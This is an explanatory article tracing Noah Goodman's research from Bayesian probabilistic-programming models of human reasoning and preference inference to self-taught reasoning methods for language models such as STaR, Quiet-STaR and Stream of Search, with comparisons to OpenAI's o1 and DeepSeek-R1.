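# Noah Goodman's path from Bayesian models of the mind to AI that teaches itself to reason

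## What did Goodman mean by reasoning as probabilistic inference?

Noah D. Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford University who studies how people and machines reason, learn and use language. He earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and moved into cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2005. His *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* lists five years there as a postdoc and research scientist before Stanford hired him in 2010. In 2024 he took a post at Google DeepMind while remaining a professor at Stanford. He works on AI safety and the later stages of training language models at DeepMind, according to *Noah Goodman*, a profile by the AI safety non-profit LawZero. He also co-founded the AI lab humans&.

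For much of that career Goodman and his collaborators described human thought as probabilistic inference. On this view people carry around uncertain knowledge of how the world produces the things they see, and to reason is to work backwards from what they see to what probably produced it. The arithmetic for working backwards is Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here d is the observation and h is one hypothesis about its cause. The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before the observation. The likelihood, P(d | h), is how strongly h predicted the observation. The sum in the denominator runs over all the competing hypotheses h′ and makes the revised probabilities add up to one. Bayesian inference raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the observation.

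### Programs with chance in them

Bayes' rule does not specify how a mind represents hypotheses. Older symbol systems, which resemble logic, can combine a few ideas into endlessly many thoughts, but they represent degrees of belief poorly. Networks of probabilities, another older tool, can represent them well, but only for variables that the modeller fixes in advance.

In 2008 Goodman and four MIT colleagues introduced a programming language called Church that offered a way to have both. A program in Church can contain random choices, such as the flip of a weighted coin. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012, a later posting of the 2008 paper) defines two basic operations on such a program. "Eval" runs it forward and returns one possible outcome, while "query" returns an outcome on condition that some statement about it is true. If the program flips two fair coins and the condition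 is that at least one landed heads, three equally likely outcomes remain, so the chance of two heads rises from a quarter to a third. A probabilistic program is one whose code can be used both to simulate a process and, when conditioned on data, to infer what happened in it.

One of their examples is wet grass. The programmer writes down how reliably rain wets the grass, how reliably a sprinkler does, and how often each occurs, then queries whether it rained on a certain day given that the grass was wet. Nobody has to work out new mathematics for the question. The simplest general method is to run the program repeatedly and discard every run in which the grass stayed dry. The same method can work for very different models, but it is too slow for large problems, so Goodman and colleagues also supply faster approximations.

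Church was a tool, and the psychological claim came in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, where Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg propose that human concepts work like the functions in a Church program. They state the hypothesis formally as "Concepts are stochastic functions", where "stochastic" means involving chance. Functions can call other functions, so concepts combine freely, and because the functions contain random choices, the combinations have probabilities.

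Gerstenberg and Goodman's main example is a Ping-Pong tournament. Each player has a fixed strength, which the program draws from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In any one game, a player has a 10% chance of being lazy and playing at half strength. A team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths, and the stronger team wins. The researchers showed people 20 patterns of results and asked how strong player A was. The correlation with the program's predictions was 0.98 for people's average judgements and 0.92 for a typical individual's, where 1 is perfect. In a follow-up, a commentator revealed that a certain player had been lazy in a certain game. The researchers added this fact to the query without changing the definitions, and the correlation was 0.97.

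These are very high numbers for psychology. The experimenters had told participants about the fixed strengths and the 10% chance of an off game, so the experiment tested how people combine such assumptions more than whether they would have made them unprompted. Goodman and colleagues' hypothesis describes what people know and what follows from it. It does not cover the mental process that gets people to the conclusion, so it does not require anyone to simulate thousands of Ping-Pong matches in their head.

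### People as planners

In that model, a coin flip determines whether a player is lazy. Later in the chapter, Goodman and colleagues replace the flip with a decision. The player considers which action would lead to a win, and may judge the other team too weak to be worth the effort. The program now has one query inside another, because the observer reasons about a player who is also reasoning. This is a planner model, which represents a person as choosing actions that tend to serve their goals, given their beliefs and biases.

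The usual formula makes the chance of an action rise with its expected utility, the amount of good that the person can expect from it by their own standards:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

The letter s stands for the situation, a for the action and EU for expected utility, while α sets how consistently the person picks the best option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and when α is large the person almost always takes the best option. At α = 1 an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Researchers call this the softmax rule. An observer can infer preferences from behaviour by applying Bayes' rule to it and asking which goals would have made the action likely.

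The rational speech act model, which Goodman published with the psychologist Michael Frank in 2012, applies the same idea to conversation. The speaker chooses words that convey the meaning well to a listener, and the listener infers the meaning from that choice. Someone who hears that "some" of the students passed concludes that not all did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed could have used the more informative word "all."

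### Ignorant and inconsistent people

The softmax rule allows only for random mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a random mistake may predict the next cigarette well but still be wrong about what the person values. They therefore include systematic errors in the planner model and infer them together with the preferences.

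The paper models two kinds of error. People can hold false beliefs, so the simulated person plans with a possibly mistaken probability distribution over how the world might be, and updates it on what they see. People also make plans that they later abandon, which the paper models with hyperbolic discounting. A reward at a delay of d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (about $3.44 in today's terms) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23), so they plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

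Such a person's next action depends on self-knowledge. Evans and colleagues call an agent Naive if it expects its future self to weigh things as it does now, and Sophisticated if it predicts its own lapses. Their formulas differ only in the delay the agent uses when it imagines its later choices. The Naive agent keeps counting the delay from today, while the Sophisticated agent resets it to zero.

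Evans and colleagues put both types in a small grid of streets with places to eat. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest path towards the Vegetarian Cafe but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues wrote the agents as short programs in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language by Goodman and Stuhlmüller, and worked backward from a given walk to the combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and self-knowledge that best explain it. The two main explanations for Alice's walk are that her choices are very noisy or that she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop. Beth's detour is also ambiguous. If a noodle shop along her route is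 closed and she might not know it, she may have been heading there.

Three experiments compared these inferences with human ones:

- 120 people rated ready-made explanations of one of the two walks, after seeing earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation (Alice) and avoiding it (Beth).
- 71 people wrote their own explanations, without the earlier trips and without assurance that the walker knew which shops were open. The three leading kinds of explanation were the same for people and model, and both put false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation.
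- 50 people saw one agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, and judged which it preferred. The cafe got 54% from the participants and a probability of 59% from the model.

The last result is the most interesting but also the weakest. A model without time inconsistency infers from the same three trips that the agent prefers doughnuts, so both the people and the model with time inconsistency used more than the count of choices. But the 54% had a margin of error of seven points either way, which includes an even split, and a share of people is a different kind of quantity from one model's degree of belief. Evans and colleagues call the work a first step and list a better standard of comparison than human guesses among the next priorities.

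A smaller example, with made-up numbers, lets the reader check the mechanism by hand. An observer sees someone walk into a doughnut shop and considers three explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of entering | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants doughnuts | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | about 59% |
| Prefers salad but feels tempted | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | about 39% |
| Prefers salad and resists | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | about 2% |

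The products add up to 0.61, and 0.36 divided by 0.61 gives 59%, which matches the model's figure above only by coincidence. A modeller who had not thought of temptation would leave out the middle row. The remaining products would then add up to 0.37, and the probability of "wants doughnuts" would rise to about 97%. The observed visit is the same and the arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the near-certainty comes entirely from the missing explanation. A recommendation system with this gap would keep offering doughnuts to many people who would rather have help avoiding them.

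### Who picks the model?

If leaving out a row can do that, the result depends heavily on who draws up the table. Marcus and Davis (2013), a psychologist and a computer scientist at New York University, made this complaint about Bayesian models of the mind, including Goodman's. They argued that researchers picked tasks on which people look rational and then picked the model that fitted.

On tasks, Marcus and Davis examined a model by other researchers in which people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by using Newton's physics plus slightly blurred vision. The model closely matched people's judgments about towers. When Marcus and Davis applied it to balance beams, which obey the same physics, it predicted that people would always answer correctly. But children and many adults make mistakes because they count the weights and forget about their distance from the middle.

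Marcus and Davis also criticized the model in Frank and Goodman's speech experiment. Participants saw three objects. Two were blue, and one of the blue objects was the only circle. Frank and Goodman assumed that a speaker who means the blue circle chooses words in proportion to how specific they are, saying "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Under standard decision theory, the speaker would always choose the best word, "circle". When Marcus and Davis put that rule into the model, it no longer fit the data well. They also objected that the task discouraged all-or-nothing answers by telling participants to divide $100 between the words.

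Goodman, Frank and four other colleagues replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). They argued that their choice rule was not ad hoc, since their work on speech had used the softmax rule throughout. The proportional rule is a special case of softmax, with utility measured as the logarithm of specificity and α set to 1. They also accused the critics of passing over relevant papers, and on rationality they answered that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded that the speech work was consistent, to the researchers' "considerable credit", but they maintained their other criticisms. They pointed out that Bayesian models in other fields used other choice rules and that nobody had offered a principle for choosing among them. For one well-known experiment with infants and squeaky toys, they counted more than 7,500 models that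 a theorist could have justified equally well.

Goodman and colleagues had the stronger argument on the narrow point about speech. The wider complaint still stands, and Church arguably strengthens it, because a language that can express any computable model does not by itself rule many out. The complaint also applies to Evans and colleagues, whose 59% rises if the modeller assigns a lower prior probability to very noisy choices. Frank (2013) had already made the sensible suggestion to keep probabilistic models as descriptions of how people think but drop the claim that people think optimally. Such a model then needs evidence for its priors and choice rule from outside the data it fits.

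### What behaviour cannot reveal

Better modelling practice would answer much of that, but not the mathematical objection that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raised in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If the tempted salad-lover in the table entered as often as the doughnut-lover, 0.9 of the time, the two explanations would be tied, even after a thousand visits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such ties always exist.

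They assume the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer must split that behaviour into a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. Even then, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and output that behaviour directly. An AI system that acts on its guess about the person's wants therefore runs a serious risk, since for any course of action there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

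Scientists normally break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but the paper's surprising result is that simplicity does not help. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and merely behaves, or that the person wants to do exactly what they happen to do. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and reliably fails to get it. The man in the doughnut shop may love doughnuts, or he may loathe them and reliably fail to avoid them.

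The results hold for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a human being must be longer than the absurd ones, and they support this by pointing to how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people infer one another's wishes all the time and so must share some such assumptions. Evans and colleagues had already built theirs in, and they acknowledge in their paper that learning preferences requires assumptions about how preferences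 relate to behaviour. Under their softmax rule with a positive α, a person is always more likely to choose what they want more, which rules out the self-defeating doughnut-hater before any data arrive. The proof therefore doesn't refute the method, but it shows that the accuracy of its answers depends on the accuracy of its assumptions about human failings.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) continue work on that catalogue in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, where they study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's accumulated regret stays small in the long run or that the learner's choices settle into the softmax pattern. They prove guarantees for some inference methods under these assumptions, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

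### From minds to language models

In his MIT talk *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, Goodman (2024) recalled that when he arrived there as a postdoc, researchers could study high-level thought only in the human mind. Language models gave him something to compare it with. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. After training on enough text, it can answer questions by continuing them.

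Goodman was excited by chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. A large model does passably on mathematical word problems when it has to answer at once, and better when it can write out steps first. Goodman compared this with the extended reflection that improves people's beliefs. In the Ping-Pong experiments, people changed their minds because they received new evidence. A model that writes a chain of thought receives no new evidence, yet its answer improves, so an explanation has to cover the process of getting from question to answer, which the Church models had set aside.

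Reasoning can also be trained. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on selected examples. In STaR, a 2022 method that Goodman co-developed, those examples come from the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Evans and colleagues were working on the reverse problem, inferring the reward from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

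## How can a language model teach itself to reason?

In his MIT talk, Goodman said it was not obvious to him why writing out steps should improve a language model's answer. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposed that steps help because people and language models both learn about the world in small pieces. On Wikipedia, a page about France names the capital but rarely mentions its climate, which is described on a page about Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can draw on both pages if it first writes down "Paris".

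### Joining up what was learned separately

The effect is easy to see in a chain of three yes/no variables, where A influences B and B influences C. Suppose A is 1 half the time. B is 1 with probability 0.9 if A is 1, and 0.1 if A is 0. C is 1 with probability 0.9 if B is 1, and 0.2 if B is 0. A learner sees many examples of A with B and of B with C, but never A with C. To find the chance that C is 1 when A is 1, it can go through both values of B:

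P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

A learner that has to answer at once may fall back on 0.55, the overall rate at which C is 1, because it has never seen A next to C. It may do this even though it already had every number it needed for the better answer.

A language model takes these steps by sampling. Starting from A=1, it writes a value for B and then a probability for C. On average, nine attempts in ten produce B=1 and an answer of 0.9, and one produces B=0 and an answer of 0.2, so the mean answer is 0.83.

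Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on ten randomly wired networks of 100 yes/no variables. They drew a million samples from each network, wrote them out as lines such as "X42=1", and trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) on the text. In the local condition, each sample contained one variable and its near neighbours, with a fifth of them removed at random. In the fully observed condition, each sample contained almost every variable. The researchers tested the transformer on 25 pairs of strongly related variables from each network, and never let both members of a pair appear in the same training sample.

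For a direct answer, the model received the value of one variable and immediately gave a probability for the other. For an answer with steps, it freely generated variables and values until it reached the target, and the researchers averaged the results of ten such runs. Because they had built the networks, they could compare both answers with the true probability, which nobody can do for text from the internet.

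The steps helped when the training data was local, but made no substantial difference when the model had seen nearly all the variables at once. In another condition, the researchers took the neighbourhoods from the wrong network, so variables that appeared together had little influence on each other. Those models never learned reliable links to chain together, and their answers stayed close to the overall rates. The locally trained models chose their own steps about as well as the researchers could choose for them, but the steps no longer helped when the researchers made the models go through irrelevant variables.

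Local training also needed less data. A model trained on all the variables, including the test pairs together, needed about 650 million tokens before its direct answers were as good as the step-by-step answers of a locally trained model after about 200 million. But answering with steps takes several runs. With only one or two, the answers were worse than direct ones, because a single run can be far from the true value. In the small chain, a run that happens to produce B=0 gives 0.2 when the true value is 0.83.

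The paper also proves a theorem for chains in which the learner sees only adjacent pairs. It assumes a learner that fits its data as well as possible while a penalty pulls every guess towards even odds. For two variables that never appear together there is no data to resist the penalty, so the direct guess is exactly 0.5 for yes/no variables. If the learner steps through every variable in between, its average estimate is

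λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × 0.5

for some λ between 0 and 1. That is closer to the truth than 0.5 is, unless the truth happens to be 0.5. The proof needs one more condition, which for yes/no variables means that P(C=1 | B=1) and P(C=1 | B=0) must add up to 1. In the chain above they add up to 1.1, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Prystawski and colleagues note that they can relax this condition for a learner that falls back on overall rates instead of even odds. Their transformers did fall back on overall rates, though the theory does not explain why.

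Goodman pointed out in the talk that nothing in the theorem refers to transformers, so the benefit should appear in any sufficiently good learner with local experience. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from artificial worlds with 100 switches, and real text is much messier. He also conceded that drifting from one variable to the next is not much like figuring something out, where a person notices a mistake and goes back. His group later trained models on examples of that kind of search.

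### Training on the attempts that worked

Locality can explain why a model gains from writing steps, but it does not make the steps any good. Goodman's group had already been working on that. People can write rationales for a model to imitate, but this is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, needed only a large set of questions with correct answers and a few worked examples. The method is a loop:

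1. Show the model the worked examples and a question, and let it write a rationale and an answer.
2. Check the answer, and throw the attempt away if it is wrong.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the rationales that remain.
4. Let the newly trained model attempt the questions, and repeat until its scores stop rising.

To avoid overfitting, every round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model. Only the improved collection of rationales carries over. Nobody checks the rationales themselves. The model is only partly "self-taught", because the answers come from outside. Goodman said in the talk that the method needs some source of information about what the answer should be. A majority vote among the model's own attempts can replace the answer key, but it works less well.

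The mathematics resembles the chain. If x is the question, r a rationale and y the answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible rationales, so r takes the place of B. Zelikman and colleagues want the model to get as many questions right as possible. Writing r̂ and ŷ for the rationale and answer that the model produces, the expected number of correct answers is

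J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)]

The sum now runs over the questions, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to change the model's parameters is the gradient of J:

∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log P(ŷ, r̂ | x)]

The last factor is the change to the model that would make this rationale and answer more likely. For a wrong answer, the formula multiplies this change by zero, which is equivalent to discarding the attempt. STaR is therefore a simple form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the formula is known as a policy gradient. STaR only approximates this formula, because it uses the model's most likely output instead of random samples and takes many training steps on each batch.

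### Showing the model the answer

Because of the zero in the formula, the model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong, so progress ends once the remaining questions are all too hard. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues mark the correct answer and ask the model for a rationale that leads to it, a step they call rationalization. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model can reason that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout. If the model then gives the marked answer, they add the rationale to the training set without the hint, as if the model had produced it unaided.

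This is close to the Bayesian inference of Goodman's earlier work. Without a hint, the model draws rationales from P(r | x), but with one it draws from something like P(r | x, y), which conditions on the answer. Goodman described the trick as importance sampling, a way to study one distribution with samples from another. Each sample should then get a weight equal to its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. If the model would write a rationale once in 1,000 attempts without the hint and once in 10 with it, the rationale's weight is 0.01.

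Goodman's group tried this correction, and it never helped. He said the weights were so extreme that applying them was much like keeping only the best rationale. So they left the correction out, and STaR gives full weight to rationales the model might almost never write without seeing the answer.

### What the loop achieved

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It initially got less than 1% of two-digit additions right, and one round of training with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without rationales. With hints, the model learned several lengths of sum at once, whereas without them it generally made little progress on longer sums until it could do those one digit shorter. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, it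 also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, longer than any it had trained on.

CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each, was a test in ordinary language:

| Model and training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, a few examples, immediate answers | 20.9% |
| GPT-J, a few examples with written steps | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% |
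| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% |

The comparison with the third row is more informative about the method than the near-tie with GPT-3. Fine-tuning on answers alone took GPT-J from 36.6% to 60.0%, so the rationales account for only about 12.5 points of the total improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, STaR raised GPT-J from 5.8% to 10.7%. Hints contributed only 0.6 points of that gain.

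STaR depends on correct answers being a sign of good reasoning, but a blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that only discussed the topic or asserted that the question implied the answer. Sampling more varied attempts made the problem worse, because more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Lucky guesses are even more common on yes/no questions. Goodman said that on logic problems with two possible answers, plain STaR reinforced so many of them that the model ended up writing gibberish. The model started improving again when his group gave it a tool that allowed only logically valid steps in certain passages. The starting model also has to be good enough to succeed sometimes, and the older GPT-2 was not, even at arithmetic.

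STaR discards wrong attempts, even though they contain information too. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) makes this objection and points to V-STaR, a later method that also trains a verifier to judge solutions. V-STaR improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common tests of coding and mathematics.

### Thinking between the words

STaR needs a set of questions with answers, and such sets cover only a small part of what people reason about. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Goodman, takes its training signal from ordinary text. A proof leaves out steps and a conversation leaves out motives, so a reader who fills them in should be better at predicting what comes next. Quiet-STaR therefore uses the next words of the text, instead of supplied answers, to check the model's reasoning.

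After every token, the model generates several short hidden thoughts between special markers that it learns to use. Generating them one position at a time would be far too slow, so the researchers found a way to generate them for all positions in parallel. A small added network called the mixing head sets how much weight to give the prediction made after a thought relative to the ordinary one. This keeps bad thoughts from spoiling the predictions early in training.

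The reward for a thought depends on how well it predicts the words that actually follow, compared with the other thoughts at the same point:

reward = log(probability with this thought) − log(average probability over the thoughts)

Suppose one thought leads the model to give the true continuation a probability of 0.4 and another leads to 0.1. The average is 0.25, so with natural logarithms the rewards are about +0.47 and −0.92. Training makes the first thought more likely. Zelikman and colleagues left out the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, though they acknowledge this may introduce some bias.

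They trained Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on web pages rich in mathematics. Its scores rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either benchmark. In these tests the model answered directly, with no visible chain of thought. Longer hidden thoughts gave larger gains. Training on more general web text raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The hidden thoughts also improved visible reasoning. On 128 GSM8K problems, a majority vote over eight written solutions was right 47.7% of the time, up from 40.6%.

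The thoughts barely helped with the average token. They helped mostly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, a question about magnesium and nitrogen, the model started to write out the equation for the reaction in its thought, which made it easier to predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. As the paper notes, this pattern fits the locality result, since these are places where it helps to recall something that is not in the text.

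The method takes a lot of computation, because the model writes many tokens of thought for each token of text, even though many tokens of text need none. The researchers also tried it on only one size of model. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces the computation by training the model in stages. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction without thought tokens.

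### Did STaR lead to o1?

In November 2023 the press reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*. Goodman, who posts on X as noahdgoodman, joked that the star stood for "Self TAught Reasoner". By the following July the project was called Strawberry, and Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) cited one unnamed source who said it had similarities to STaR. Goodman, who was not familiar with Strawberry, told Reuters that in theory STaR could take language models beyond human-level intelligence, a prospect he called "both exciting and terrifying".

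OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September and has since deprecated it. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to improve its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's GPT-4o. OpenAI did not give the training recipe or name any predecessor in the announcement.

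Goodman evidently saw OpenAI's o1 as related to his own work. When someone at the MIT talk asked whether self-taught reasoning carries over from one task to another, he said that his lab had about eight GPUs, the chips used for training, but that friends in San Francisco had roughly six million and had found that it does. He pointed to o1. Tenenbaum, who introduced him, also saw good reason to believe that OpenAI was scaling up closely related ideas, but admitted that nobody knew for sure.

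The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, which allows a proper comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, a model that learned without any human-written rationales. It wrote 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded under simple rules for correct answers and the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and at one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step.

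As in STaR, the model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the answer, and training reinforces what worked. But R1-Zero also learned from its failures. The training algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, where STaR would use 1 and 0. The finished R1 model is closer to STaR in that, midway through its training, DeepSeek collected R1's own attempts, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them.

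These similarities don't show who learned from whom, because the underlying techniques are older than any of these systems. Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration for STaR from expert iteration, an earlier reinforcement learning technique based on self-play. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in the Go program AlphaGo. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* credits much of OpenAI's work on reasoning to MathGen, an internal team that was training models for high school mathematics competitions in 2022, the year STaR came out. OpenAI may well have drawn on STaR, but no public document shows that it did.

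In January 2025, Mark Chen of OpenAI congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. The next day noahdgoodman joked about the question of credit by congratulating OpenAI in nearly the same words. He wrote that OpenAI's "opaque tweets" showed it had "(independently)" found some of the ideas his group had reached on the way to STaR.

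STaR's influence on published research is easier to trace. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses STaR's cycle of sampling and checking as the starting point for training models to search for solutions. Researchers were still using the basic idea in November 2026, by then partly to shorten reasoning. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) looks for points where a model already has enough to answer but keeps reasoning. The model then writes shorter continuations that still reach the right answer, and is trained to prefer them.

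## What makes self-improvement work, and where does it stall?

STaR can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. Later papers that Goodman co-wrote examine what else self-improvement requires: useful habits of reasoning, a reliable way to check the model's work, and a supply of suitable problems.

### Learning from dead ends

Unlike people solving a hard puzzle, language models before o1 rarely backtracked after a failed step in their chains of thought. In his MIT talk, Goodman considered three possible reasons: that text cannot represent a search, that transformers cannot learn to backtrack, or that they have seen too few examples, because people publish their solutions and leave out the dead ends. He immediately dismissed the first, since any search program can print its steps as it runs.

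In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the missing examples were the problem. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. They ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 puzzles with four starting numbers each. They then trained two small transformers from scratch, one on transcripts of the searches, including wrong turns, and the other only on ideal solutions.

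About 43% of the transcripts never reached the target, so the search-trained model had only 285,000 correct solutions to learn from, while the model trained on ideal solutions had 500,000. The search-trained model still solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the other. It did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it had learned from, but those ran as ordinary programs with reliable arithmetic, while the model had to do the arithmetic itself.

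The researchers then let the search-trained model learn from its own attempts. STaR added about 5 percentage points in three rounds and then stopped helping. A more elaborate reinforcement learning method added about 6 points before it levelled off too. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles left unsolved when the researchers generated the data. That figure somewhat overstates their ability, because another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those puzzles. The models solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

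### Four habits

*Stream of Search* gave a model its habits by design, but most language models pick up theirs from whatever text they train on, and some pick up more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started out poor at Countdown. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

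The researchers traced the difference to four habits. In one of their puzzles, a player has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The examples in the table are invented for that puzzle.

| Habit | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result along the way | "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, so this works." |
| Backtracking | Giving up an approach that fails | "30 + 25 is 55, and 3 and 4 can't bring that down to 32. Try something else." |
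| Subgoal setting | Splitting the problem into steps | "First make an 8, then use the 4." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8 from the other three numbers." |

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write Countdown solutions that displayed particular habits. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved substantially and could match or exceed Qwen. When the examples contained only blank or filler text instead of reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone did not help.

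Priming also worked equally well when every example showed the right habits but reached a wrong answer. Correctness still mattered, because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers. The flawed examples only had to show Llama how to search, and the reward could then train it to reach correct answers.

Priming on Countdown to get better at Countdown is a narrow test, so the researchers also changed Llama's general training. They sampled 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web text and found that few contained verification or backtracking. From one collection, OpenWebMath, they built a set rich in the four habits and a control set with few of them, both 8.3 million tokens long. After further training on the rich set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, while the control set brought little benefit. However, a larger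 Qwen model had rewritten the documents in both sets, and its instructions asked for the habits only in the rich set. The result shows that training text can supply these habits, but not that unedited web pages would be enough.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, are less convinced that the habits matter so much. They counted the habits in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct answers to problems it could solve only after reinforcement learning. Subgoal setting and summarising were common, but verification, backtracking and backward chaining were rare. However, counting how often a habit appears in correct answers does not measure what would happen without it. The priming experiments changed the habits and measured the result, though only on one game. Both studies may well be right about their own tasks,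 since working through a physics question requires less trial and error than Countdown.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Good habits are of little use if training rewards the wrong attempts. Bayes' rule shows how much damage lucky guesses can do to STaR. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, always gets those right, and guesses the rest of the time. On true/false questions half of the guesses pass too, so the share of sound reasoning among the attempts that STaR keeps is

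0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

With five answer options it would be 56%. With long sums, where lucky guesses almost never happen, it would be close to 100%.

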